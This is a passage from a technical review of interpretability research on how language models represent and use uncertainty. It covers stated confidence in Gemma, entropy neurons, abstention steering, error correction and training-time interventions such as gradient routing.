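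Token probability is harder to exclude as an explanation. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* compared two directions at the same position in Gemma 3 27B, one separating high from low stated confidence and the other separating high from low answer probability. Their cosine similarity was about 0.80 at layer 32, so an activation swap that transfers one will usually transfer much of the other. The similarity was only 0.35 to 0.48 across layers 31 to 40 in the newer Gemma 4 31B, so that model would be better for separating the two.

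The activations at the newline may also encode the model's tendency to keep its answer. In Gemma 4, a probe at this position predicted whether the model would later keep its answer or abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for whether the answer was correct. At the last token of the question, before the model had an answer, the AUROC for abstention was only 0.68. Swapping the newline activations could therefore change the confidence rating by transferring this tendency, without transferring an estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct.

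The researchers also had only 221 trials with low-confidence recipients, so they sampled them with replacement to reach 400. Treating the repeats as separate questions would make the results for these recipients look more precise than they are.

### Did the altered activations stay within the normal range?

An intervention can change a rating simply by producing activations that the model doesn't normally have. To check for this, the researchers measured the similarity between layer 25 activations before and after each intervention, and compared it with the similarity between ordinary trials.

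| Intervention at the newline | Cosine with the original | Length relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Steering, scale 2 | 0.999 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| Steering, scale 5 | 0.992 to 0.994 | 0.91 to 1.10 |
| Corruption before patching | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| Mean ablation | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Ordinary pairs of trials, middle 90% | 0.998 to 1.000 | 0.90 to 1.10 |

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that every intervention kept activations well within the normal range, but steering at scale 5 did not. It rotated the activation by 6 to 7 degrees, whereas ordinary activations rarely differ by more than about 4 degrees. Leaving the normal range probably does not explain the steering effect, because smaller scales also worked, and steering the next token at scale 5 moved its activation outside the range by a similar amount without changing the ratings.

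The check is also less sensitive than it looks. Nearly all pairs of ordinary trials have a cosine of at least 0.998, even though some trials are very confident and others very unconfident. Most of the activation must therefore be common to every trial, so a large change in the small part that varies would hardly affect the cosine. Subtracting the average activation before comparing trials would make such a change easier to see.

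The researchers say they checked all four interventions, but they give no figures for the swap. Each swapped activation came from a real trial, so it was normal by itself, but the combination of one question's newline with another question's answer might be abnormal. The same-confidence swaps are a better control for that problem than any measurement of the newline alone.

### More than token probabilities

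Kumaran and colleagues tested the simplest explanation of stated confidence, which is that the model reports how probable its answer's tokens were. They predicted the ratings from six summaries of those probabilities, including the average, the minimum and the values for the first and last tokens. The six summaries together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings. Adding the newline's activations at layer 40 explained a further 38%.

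The 38% figure is probably too low. The newline's activations alone explained about 75% of the variance in another analysis that used a different probe setting. Either way, the newline contains much information about the rating that the six summaries lack.

The researchers take this as a sign of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the additional information doesn't seem to make the ratings more accurate. The average token probability distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the ratings did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71).

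*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* examined the part of stated confidence that answer probabilities did not explain. Across eight combinations of model and dataset, this remainder predicted later abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64. For correctness, the median was 0.49, no better than chance. The newline's additional information therefore seems to be mostly about something other than whether the answer is right.

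If stated confidence came from the same signals that produced the answer, intervening on activations at the answer colon should change the rating. Steering, restoring and ablating them all had no effect, and a probe there explained only about 20% of the variance in ratings.

This combination is more informative than ablation alone, which could have had no effect at the answer colon because another site held a copy of the confidence information. Steering the colon should still have changed the rating if later tokens were taking confidence from it. However, the test covers only the first token of the answer, because Gemma computes the probabilities of later answer tokens at the answer's own positions. Steering the last of these positions did change the rating.

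### How information reaches the rating

To trace how information gets from the answer to the rating, the researchers blocked attention between chosen positions. They set the attention weights from one token to another to zero in every head, which stops information from passing directly between the two. In the main prompt, more than a hundred tokens of instructions separate the newline from the final colon, so they also used a short prompt that just asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and blocked attention in 12 consecutive layers at a time.

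| Prompt | Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Final colon to question and answer | About 10%, the same as the control |
| Short | Final colon to newline | About 21% |
| Short | Newline to answer | About 20% |
| Long | Final colon to question and answer | About 10%, the same as the control |
| Long | Final colon to newline | No more than the control |
| Long | All later tokens to newline | 20% |
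| Long | All later tokens to answer | 70% |
| Long | All later tokens except the newline to answer | 40% |

With the short prompt, blocking the newline's access to the answer did the most harm at layers 22 to 28, and blocking the final colon's access to the newline did the most harm at layers 30 to 36. This fits the steering results and suggests that information passes from the answer to the newline and then to the final colon.

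In the long prompt, 20% of the ratings changed when the researchers stopped every token after the newline from attending to it. Blocking only the final colon from attending to the newline did not reveal this dependence, because the instruction tokens in between can also take information from the newline and pass it on.

Kumaran and colleagues also conclude that these experiments rule out just-in-time computation, because the final colon did not need direct access to the question or answer. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since instruction tokens after the request could compute confidence from the answer and pass the result to the final colon. Blocking only the colon's direct access to the question and answer would not prevent this.

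The last three rows of the table make such a route plausible. Cutting off the newline left 80% of the ratings unchanged, so most ratings did not depend on it. When the newline was the only later token with access to the answer, 40% of the ratings still changed, so it could not fully replace the other routes. Some of the information that reached the other tokens from the answer may already have been a finished assessment, since steering also worked at the last answer token. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the rating Gemma computes after the request.

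The researchers describe cached retrieval as the dominant mechanism but not the only one. The results from the swap and the short prompt are good evidence that cached retrieval occurs, but it is less certain that it dominates, particularly in the long prompt.

### A second copy in Magistral's reasoning

Kumaran and colleagues repeated the main experiments with Qwen 2.5 7B, with a 0–100 scale in Gemma, and with questions from a mathematics dataset and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The newline mattered in each case, though steering was weaker in Qwen. The most instructive replication used Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral AI model that writes out its reasoning before answering.

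In Magistral, restoring the activations at the newline recovered a substantial part of the model's stated confidence, while restoring those at the next token had no effect. Replacing the newline activations with a donor's also moved the rating towards the donor's, mainly when the recipient's confidence was low and the donor's was high. But ablating the newline activations had no more effect than ablating those at the next token, so an experimenter who tried only ablation would have concluded that the newline plays no part in stated confidence.

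The difference comes from what each experiment left intact. Before restoring the newline, the researchers had corrupted the question, the whole reasoning trace and the answer, so the restored newline was the main source of information about confidence. The ablation left the reasoning trace untouched. Probes predicted the rating increasingly well towards the end of the trace, and at its last token they did about as well as at the newline. The information could have reached the final colon from there.

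The ablation could have shown an effect, because ablating the final colon caused substantial disruption. Magistral rated about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which could have made changes hard to detect, but the researchers used the 200 most and 200 least confident trials for this test. Redundancy is therefore the most likely explanation, but they did not confirm it by ablating the newline and the end of the trace together. The probes show that the second copy is readable, but not that the model uses it at the final colon.

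### Later studies

In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) ran the missing kind of test on a related behaviour in Gemma. They showed the model its own answer and asked whether it was correct. They scored its replies with d′, which is 0 if "yes" is as common for wrong answers as for right ones, and rises as the model gets better at telling them apart.

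| Intervention | d′ |
|---|---|
| None | 1.17 |
| Corrupt the answer | 0.09 |
| Corrupt the answer, restore the newline at layer 30 | 0.89 |
| Ablate the last answer token at layer 27 | 0.82 |
| Ablate the last answer token and the newline at layer 27 | 0.31 |

Restoring the newline recovered about 74% of the loss. Ablating it alone changed d′ by at most 0.062 at any layer, but ablating it when the last answer token was already ablated removed most of the remaining ability. The two sites appear to hold overlapping information, and the newline's contribution shows only when the information at the last answer token is missing. The same pattern appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B.

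This evidence strongly supports the redundancy explanation, but it concerns error detection rather than stated confidence. It also comes largely from the same team as the original study and uses the same two models.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, a different group, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), studied why two 3-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, state high confidence in wrong answers. They measured confidence as the average logit of high numbers minus that of low numbers, and compared prompts containing the model's wrong answer with prompts containing the correct one. They focused on cases where substituting the correct answer lowered the model's confidence.

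Most of the components that mattered were MLP layers and attention heads in the middle and later layers. In the Qwen model, the measure was originally 10.05 on PopQA questions. Replacing the outputs of the top ten components one at a time lowered it by amounts that add up to about 20.3, twice the original value, but replacing all ten together lowered it by only 8.5. The components' effects must overlap heavily, probably because some components pass on the outputs of others.

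Zhao and colleagues replaced components at the final prompt token, where the model writes its rating, so their results are consistent with those components either retrieving a stored assessment or making a new one. The circuit responded to which answer the model had given, largely regardless of whether that answer was correct, which is consistent with the weak link between stated confidence and correctness in Gemma.

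The newline experiments may be difficult to extend to small models, because a swap needs enough low-confidence donors. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. Such models would supply few low-confidence donors without a different prompt.

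### Do uncertainty and factual recall share circuits?

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied uncertainty at an earlier point, before the model writes an answer. They conclude that language models produce uncertainty in the same parts of the network that recall facts. This seems at first to conflict with the finding that interventions at Gemma's answer colon had no effect on stated confidence.

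The researchers used eight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. For each question, they sampled 32 answers and recorded the share that were correct. They then trained a probe to predict this share from the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. The probe's output, called P(IK) for "probability that I know", estimates whether the model will answer correctly, not whether a particular answer is right.

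The first test was causal tracing, which is activation patching with a corrupted input. It set the embeddings of a question's subject to zero, restored the activation at one site, and measured both the probability of the correct answer and the probe's output. If the two depend on the same sites, restoring each site should recover both by the same amount.

This prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in most cases. On 403 of 414 combinations of model and question, it did better than predictions with the sites shuffled, at the 5% significance level. The researchers made the questions by rewriting factual statements from the CounterFact dataset.

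For the other four datasets, they removed whole attention or MLP layers by setting their outputs to zero. They ablated one layer at a time and predicted the fall in accuracy from the change in the probe's output. These predictions were better than those made with shuffled layers in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, but they explained a median of only 33% of the variation. Because large models often tolerate losing a single layer, they also ablated random sets of layers and estimated each layer's effect by regression. The effects on accuracy and on the probe were significantly correlated at the 5% level in all but one combination, though one explained only 6% to 53% of the variation in the other.

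These results show that the same layers tend to matter for both, but not that the two share a circuit, since one layer can perform two separate computations. Teplica and colleagues note that setting an early or late MLP layer to zero sometimes stops a model from producing coherent language, which would lower any measure of performance. The overlap was also incomplete, because the attention heads that carried the answer to the last token were often in different layers from those that carried the uncertainty.

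The probe's design makes some overlap almost inevitable. The researchers trained it to predict correctness from the final activation at the position that produces the answer's first token, so restoring the activation that supplies the answer also restores the probe's input. The probe was also a poor measure of uncertainty on some datasets. For Llama 2 13B on one set of school science questions, its balanced accuracy was 50.1%, about chance.

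The studies measured different quantities, which largely resolves the conflict over Gemma's answer colon. Teplica and colleagues measured what a probe could read before the model answered, but did not test stated confidence. A P(IK) signal could be present at Gemma's answer colon without affecting its confidence rating, which may depend on the finished answer instead.

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* supports this distinction. The probe directions for P(IK) and for error detection had a cosine similarity of 0.007 at layer 30 of Gemma. Random directions in such a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, so this mainly rules out a strong alignment. A more informative result is that, after the researchers accounted for P(IK), the newline still helped to predict whether the model would change its answer and whether the new answer would be correct.

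Stated confidence and factual recall could still share components, because a transformer uses the same layers at every token position. An MLP layer might help to recall a fact at the answer colon and help to assess the answer at the newline. Kumaran and colleagues intervened on positions, while Teplica and colleagues removed layers at every position, so a null result at the answer colon is weak evidence about which layers contribute to stated confidence. To connect the two findings, a researcher could identify the layers that matter most for recall and ablate their outputs only at the newline. The answer would already be fixed in the prompt, so if this changed the confidence rating more than ablating other layers there did, it would suggest that the model also uses its recall layers to assess its answer.

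## Which behaviour counts as using uncertainty

Agarwal and colleagues found that removing the entropy axis in Pythia-410M hardly changed how closely the model's predictive entropy matched a Bayesian value. The same direction might still affect whether the model declines a question or detects a mistake, so any claim that a model uses an uncertainty representation has to name the behaviour that the representation affects.

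| Behaviour | Typical measure | A change the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | Spread of the next-token probabilities | The model favours a different answer just as strongly |
| Calibration against a known posterior | Average gap from the Bayesian entropy | The gap grows on some prompts and shrinks equally on others |
| Abstention | Share of questions the model declines | Confidence falls, but not far enough for the model to decline |
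| Error correction | Share of wrong answers the model repairs | The model notices more errors but cannot repair them |

Suppose a multiple-choice question includes an option to decline, and a model always picks the most probable option. It gives its best answer a probability of 0.5, declining 0.3 and another answer 0.2, so it answers. If an intervention swaps the first two probabilities, the model declines, but the entropy stays at about 1.49 bits. If the intervention instead halves every logit, the entropy rises but the order of the options doesn't change, so the model gives the same answer as before.

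A null result on entropy does not rule out an effect on abstention, or vice versa. If an intervention leaves every next-token probability on a prompt unchanged, it cannot affect any choice the model makes with that token. But even this stronger null result covers only the prompts tested, and the word-labelling prompts used with Pythia never gave the model a reason to decline.

### Neurons that change entropy but not the answer

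Some components in real models, called "entropy neurons", have much the same effect as halving the logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they work. A neuron here is one hidden unit of an MLP layer, which adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. Entropy neurons are in the last MLP layer, and their vectors are unusually long but have little direct effect on the logits.

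The unembedding matrix converts the residual stream into logits. In GPT-2 Small, the stream has 768 dimensions, and the matrix barely responds to about a dozen directions in it. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. This increases the stream's norm, so the final LayerNorm scales all the logits down.

As a simplified example, suppose LayerNorm only divides the stream by its length. The stream is (3, 4, 0), and the gap between two labels' logits is five times the first entry after the division. The length is 5, so the gap is 5 × 3/5 = 3 and the entropy is about 0.28 bits. An entropy neuron then adds 12 to the third entry, which the unembedding does not use. The length becomes 13 and the gap falls to 5 × 3/13 ≈ 1.15, so the entropy rises to about 0.79 bits, although the model still prefers the same label.

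To separate the two routes, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's prediction loss changed. They did this once with LayerNorm working normally, which gives the total effect, and once with its divisor frozen at the original value, which gives the direct effect. The share of the effect that passes through LayerNorm is then

mediated share = 1 − direct effect ÷ total effect

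In the example, removing the neuron's contribution lowers the entropy from 0.79 to 0.28 bits. With the divisor held at 13, the same removal leaves the entropy at 0.79, so the direct effect is zero and the mediated share is 1. In GPT-2 Small, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect for the six entropy neurons, but about equal to it for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

The strongest of the six neurons seems to work as a hedge. It slightly worsens correct predictions and limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues tested it on sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact repeat, where the model becomes very confident during the second half. Holding the neuron at or below its average activation from the first half reduced entropy in the second half by up to 70%. Disabling three attention heads that detect repetition brought the neuron's activation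 close to its first-half level.

This is good evidence that the neuron controls entropy in response to something in the text, but weaker evidence that it responds to an uncertainty signal, because it may be responding only to repetition.

Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia-410M, though their effect was weaker there. In the same last layer (layer 23), they found "token frequency neurons", which move the output towards or away from the token frequencies in the training text. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in Pythia, so removing the entropy axis from the value vectors at layer 23 could not have changed these neurons' activations. The null result from that ablation is therefore not evidence for or against the best-known entropy controls in the model depending on uncertainty.

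Later studies mostly support the mechanism but leave its purpose less clear. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B that lie partly along the directions the unembedding ignores. Removing some of them changed entropy far more than removing random features, while removing others had almost no effect. The strongest effect shrank when the normalization was frozen. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that, in GPT-2, the neurons become inactive once fine-tuning has removed LayerNorm.

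Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found largely the same entropy neurons in models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They conclude that these neurons do not explain why the two versions differ in confidence. The overlap alone does not rule out that explanation, since the same neurons could be more active in one version. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) investigates whether entropy neurons help regulate how much a model copies from its prompt instead of using what it learned in training.

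### Steering Gemma's decision to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests abstention in four phases. The researchers made factual questions multiple-choice, with four options each. In the first phase, models had to choose an option, and the researchers recorded its probability, rescaled to match accuracy more closely. The second phase added a fifth option, for declining to answer. The researchers told the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. In the third phase they steered Gemma 3 27B, and in the fourth they told models to decline whenever their confidence was below a given level.

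Gemma declined about 27% of questions in the second phase. After adjustment for question difficulty, each 0.1 increase in first-phase confidence was associated with about 43% lower odds of declining. The option to decline could not have influenced the confidence scores, because they were recorded before it was offered. The result is still a correlation, and something else could affect both confidence and whether the model declines.

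For the steering test, the researchers computed each question's margin, the highest probability among the four answers minus the probability of declining. They averaged Gemma's activations at the last prompt token over 25 questions with large margins and subtracted the average over 25 with small margins. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly. They then added or subtracted the resulting vector on 500 new questions, scaled to at most about 6% of the activation's length.

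Without steering, Gemma declined to answer about 28% of the questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the rate rose to 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence and fell to 7.0% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

The additional abstentions were not very selective. At the low-confidence extreme of steering, Gemma answered 33.5% of questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the other extreme, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. About half of the additional answers were therefore correct, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so low-confidence steering made Gemma withhold many answers it could have got right.

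### What the mediation analysis measures

A mediation analysis estimates how much of an intervention's effect passes through some intermediate quantity. The researchers compared two such quantities:

confidence shift = change in the highest answer probability − change in the probability of declining

policy shift = predicted chance of declining with steering − predicted chance without it, at the same confidence

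Steering changes the confidence shift by an estimated 0.11 per unit, and the confidence shift changes the log-odds of declining by an estimated −5.15 per unit. Multiplying these estimates gives an effect through the confidence shift of about −0.55, or 67.1% of the total effect of −0.82. The policy shift accounted for −0.22, or 26.2%, and a direct effect of −0.32 remained. These three effects add up to more than the total because effects on log-odds do not simply add, so the percentages are not shares of a whole.

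The researchers conclude that steering worked mainly by changing confidence and only secondarily by changing the rule for when to decline. The confidence shift cannot support that distinction, because it is almost a measure of whether Gemma declined. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it declined exactly when the probability of declining exceeded that of every answer. We can therefore work out whether it declined by adding the confidence shift to the question's original margin.

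A change only in willingness to decline would also look like a change in confidence. Suppose the four answers have probabilities of 0.37, 0.15, 0.13 and 0.10, and declining has 0.25. If steering only lowers the probability of declining to 0.10, the other probabilities rise in proportion and the first becomes 0.44. The confidence shift is 0.07 + 0.15 = 0.22, even though the relative probabilities Gemma assigns to the four answers have not changed. Measuring the probabilities among the four answers alone, or asking for stated confidence in a separate run, would be a better test.

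### Can the signal move the model, or does the model normally use it?

The steering result shows that this direction can change Gemma's decision. The direction was built from differences between ordinary questions, so activations also vary along it without any intervention. The two groups of questions used to build it differed more in average answer confidence (0.64 and 0.29) than in the probability of declining (0.12 and 0.27). This makes it plausible that Gemma normally uses something along this direction, but the vector could also carry a general tendency to decline.

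To test whether Gemma normally uses the direction, a researcher could hold the coordinate along it at its average and repeat the second phase. If Gemma does use it, first-phase confidence should become a worse predictor of which questions Gemma declines. The overall rate of declining might not change, so measuring only that rate could miss the effect.

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) show why a model's general tendency to decline matters. They found separate directions in Qwen3-4B for declining ambiguous questions, questions that require knowledge the model lacks, and harmful requests. Each direction came from 64 pairs of prompts that differed only in the feature that should make the model decline. Adding or subtracting these directions in the middle layers changed how often the model declined, while random vectors had no effect.

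Intervening on one direction also affected the behaviour associated with another. When the researchers asked who plays an invented character in a real film, Qwen3-4B expressed uncertainty, but after they subtracted the direction for harmful requests, it named an invented actress. A model may decline because a request is dangerous or because it doesn't know the answer, so a change in whether it declines does not show that an intervention changed its uncertainty. The directions had low cosine similarities at their most effective layers, from 0.09 to 0.19, but these were well above what random directions would give.

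Abstention also depends heavily on the prompt. In the fourth phase of the Gemma experiment, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of questions under the first wording until the required confidence reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one with the highest rate of declining at a threshold of 100%. An ablation with the original wording would have had little abstention to remove, regardless of how much confidence affects abstention under the new wording.

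### Recognizing an unanswerable question without declining it

A model can also hold information that seems to call for abstention and still answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe at layer 15 distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy. Yet the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and about 27% of the answerable ones, so it was no more likely to abstain when a question was unanswerable.

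On average, the unanswerable questions that the model answered were further towards the unanswerable end of the probe's direction than those it declined. We would expect the opposite if that direction caused the model to decline.

This gap does not show that the model ignores a judgement of its own. The answerable questions came from trivia and similar datasets, while those labelled unanswerable included subjective, hypothetical and speculative questions, so the probe may partly detect the type of question. Discussing a subjective question instead of abstaining can also be reasonable. Another language model decided which responses counted as abstentions, with a manual check of only 15 examples.

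Itai and colleagues tested the problem of mismatched sources directly and found that directions built from separate datasets affected abstention consistently less than directions built from their matched pairs. A useful next step for Llama would be to fit the probe on pairs that differ only in answerability and then intervene on the probe's direction.

*TRAPSBench* (2026) reports a related gap in vision-language models, which encode that they should abstain but often fail to express it. Steering a single layer changed whether models abstained in all three model families, and worked best in late layers. A late intervention can push the output towards abstaining without involving the earlier representation, so this result does not show that the representation and the output are connected.

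### Detecting an error, changing the answer and repairing it

Error correction involves flagging a wrong answer, changing it and getting the new answer right, and a model can succeed at one of these steps but fail at another. In their study of error detection, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to judge its first answer to each question and then let it answer again. Gemma accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. It changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had accepted. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time, whether or not it had flagged the error.

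Overall accuracy, which rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, is a poor measure of whether Gemma uses a signal to detect errors. Out of 1,000 questions, about 245 first answers were wrong. Gemma flagged about 78 of these and, at the rates above, repaired about 40 wrong answers in total. If an ablation removed error detection, so that Gemma treated every wrong answer like the ones it had accepted, it would still repair about 22. Losing error detection entirely would therefore lower final accuracy by less than two percentage points.

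Flagging an error and correcting it also seem to depend on different information. Stated confidence predicted whether Gemma would flag a wrong answer (AUROC 0.74) but hardly predicted whether a changed answer would be right (0.52). A probe at the newline after the answer predicted the latter somewhat better (0.61). A null result on repair could therefore mean that the model lacks the right fact, not that it failed to use its uncertainty.

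### Injected doubt

Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor In Situ*, distinguished noticing an error from responding to doubt. Four open models solved mathematics problems and, after each step, wrote one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence that they were on track overall. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first error in each faulty solution. In a separate test, it had found the exact step in 85 of 100 faulty solutions.

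Across 2,017 faulty solutions, each model's average on-track confidence at the first error was between 95.1% and 99.9%. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, confidence barely distinguished valid steps from invalid ones (AUROC 0.500 to 0.561). Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of any other model's.

Theron then cut solutions off after a chosen step, replaced both percentages with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. The table shows how often the final answer was correct.

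| Model | Wrong step, 95% tag | Wrong step, 10% tag | Right step, 95% tag | Right step, 10% tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

The low tag helped every model recover from errors. The two tags have the same format, so the difference in their effects must come from their content. But the low tag also made models abandon valid work. It would raise overall accuracy only if enough of the steps that received it were wrong, with the threshold ranging from about 36% for Qwen to 67% for Mistral.

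Theron concludes that models fail to correct themselves mainly because they do not detect their errors, not because they fail to respond to doubt. The results support this for the confidence that models write while solving a problem. They do not show that the models lack an internal error signal, because Theron changed text in the prompt and did not examine activations. A model could treat "10%" as an instruction to look again, through a mechanism that its internal uncertainty does not affect.

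Written confidence this close to 100% would also be a poor outcome measure for an ablation experiment. If removing an internal uncertainty signal made Phi-4 more confident, its average rating could rise only from 99.9% to 100%. The logits of the number tokens would have more room to change. The share of errors the model later corrects would show whether the signal affects what it does next.

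## Interventions during training

Ablation, patching and steering change a model after training. If removing an uncertainty direction ruins the model's calibration, the model depends on that direction, but it might have learned the task equally well with a different one. If removing it has no effect, the model may still have needed the direction earlier in training. Three experiments are needed to distinguish these possibilities. The errors in the table are hypothetical and assume a model whose error is 0.01 bits when nothing is removed.

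| Question | Experiment | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Does the trained model depend on the representation? | Train normally, then remove it | 0.30 bits |
| Can another representation replace it? | Train normally, remove it, then train further without it | 0.02 bits |
| Does the model need it to learn the behaviour? | Remove it from the first training step onwards | 0.01 bits |

This model depends heavily on the representation, but more training can nearly make up for its loss, and the model can learn the task without it. An ordinary ablation would have shown only the dependence.

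Agarwal and colleagues list training-time interventions among the experiments that could support stronger causal claims about Pythia-410M's entropy axis and leave them to future work.

### Blocking a direction while the model learns

The most direct method is to apply directional ablation in every forward pass of training. Concept ablation fine-tuning (2025) does this during fine-tuning. The researcher picks a direction, removes it from each activation, computes the loss from the edited activations and updates the weights as usual.

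The projection also changes what the earlier layers learn. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h′, the gradient that reaches h is g − (g·u)u. For example, if g = (3, 4) and u = (1, 0), the gradient at h is (0, 4). The projection therefore removes both the later layers' input along u and the earlier layers' training signal to write along u.

A milder version leaves the activations unchanged and removes the component along u from the gradient only. Later layers can still learn to use whatever lies along u, but training no longer shapes what the earlier layers write there. If the model learns the task anyway, it may be using a signal that was present from the start.

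Researchers can also remove directions from the weight gradients. In *Mode Dynamics*, Honarvar (2026) did this with a one-layer transformer on an induction task, where the model must find an earlier copy of a symbol and output the symbol that followed it. Honarvar first trained the model normally, recorded how all its weights moved, and extracted the main directions of that movement, called modes. Honarvar then retrained the model from the same initial weights, but removed from every gradient the modes that had most affected the output, so the weights never moved along them.

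| Removed from every gradient | Accuracy on new examples at step 7,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% |
| Top mode | 29.8% |
| Top three modes | 21.5% |
| Top five modes | 38.6% |
| Modes with similar weight movement but less effect on the output | 86–89% |
| Top modes with the weights shuffled within each matrix | About 96% |

The last two rows rule out the explanation that blocking any equally large movement would have done the same damage. But the modes came from a run that had already succeeded from the same starting point, so the experiment blocked the solution that run had found. None of the runs without their top modes reached 90% accuracy by step 10,000, though they might have found another solution later. A mode also spans weights throughout the model, so the result does not show that any particular representation was necessary.

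The same design would suit an uncertainty direction, but researchers would have to project the direction out of the final weight update as well as the gradient. Optimizers such as Adam rescale each weight's gradient separately, which can bring back movement along the removed direction.

### Choosing where a signal is learned

Gradient routing lets each training example update only chosen parts of a network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply gradients by a mask that depends on the example. At a chosen layer with activation a and mask m, they compute

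output = m × a + (1 − m) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The output is always a, so the forward pass does not change. Where m is 1 the model learns normally, and where m is 0 it learns nothing through that activation.

Researchers trained a 303-million-parameter language model and, whenever the next token was "California", let gradients pass through only one entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that entry was also aligned with related tokens such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", and adding a single number to it made the model write about California.

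In principle, a researcher could reserve an entry for uncertainty in the same way and ablate it afterwards. This would be harder than for "California", which picks out particular tokens, because every prediction has some uncertainty. Routing the gradients from all high-entropy predictions into one entry would also put everything else the model learns from those predictions there. The researcher would also need to check whether information about uncertainty had leaked outside the entry. In an experiment on images of digits, Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0–4 to one half of an encoding and 5–9 to the other, then trained a separate decoder on each half. The decoder for the 5–9 half produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, so that half contained little information about those digits.

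Interchange intervention training builds activation patching into the training process. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduces it as a way to make a network carry out a chosen algorithm. For uncertainty, the algorithm could have one variable for the favoured label and another for how strongly the evidence favours it. One training step would then work like this:

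1. Assign the strength variable to a site in the network.
2. Take one prompt where the algorithm gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, and another where it gives "negative" 0.6.
3. Run the network on the first prompt, with the site's activation copied from the second.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. It now favours "positive" with a probability of only 0.6.
5. Penalize the network for any difference from 0.6, and update its weights.

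*On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) writes the combined loss as

total loss = task loss + λ × interchange loss

where λ sets how much the swaps matter. If the interchange loss reaches zero, the algorithm is a correct higher-level description of the network's causal structure, according to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025). In practice, a researcher can check this only on the swaps that they test. *pyvene* (2024), a software library for interventions, supports this kind of training and gives an example with layer 8 of GPT-2.

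A network trained this way uses uncertainty because the loss required it to, so it doesn't show whether ordinary models do. It would make a good positive control, though, because the researcher knows what the site represents and that it affects the output. If ablating the site has no measurable effect, the ablation method is too insensitive to support a null result elsewhere. The Pythia experiments had no such control.

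### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

Changing the architecture can block a known mechanism rather than a direction. For uncertainty, the closest evidence concerns entropy neurons, which make predictions less certain by increasing the number that the final LayerNorm divides by. Holding that number constant stops these neurons from affecting the output in this way.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* replaces the divisor with a fixed average at every normalization step in four GPT-2 models. Making this change everywhere at once broke the models, so the researchers changed one normalization step at a time and fine-tuned in between. They also added a penalty that kept the length of the residual stream vector similar across tokens. The control models were fine-tuned for the same number of steps but kept LayerNorm. The table gives the models' losses on held-out web text, where lower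 is better.

| Model | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

An increase of 0.025 means the model gives the correct token about 2.5% less probability on a typical prediction. Further fine-tuning did not close the gap. The procedure takes little compute for a small model. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024), an earlier version of the work, needed two GPU-hours for GPT-2 Small.

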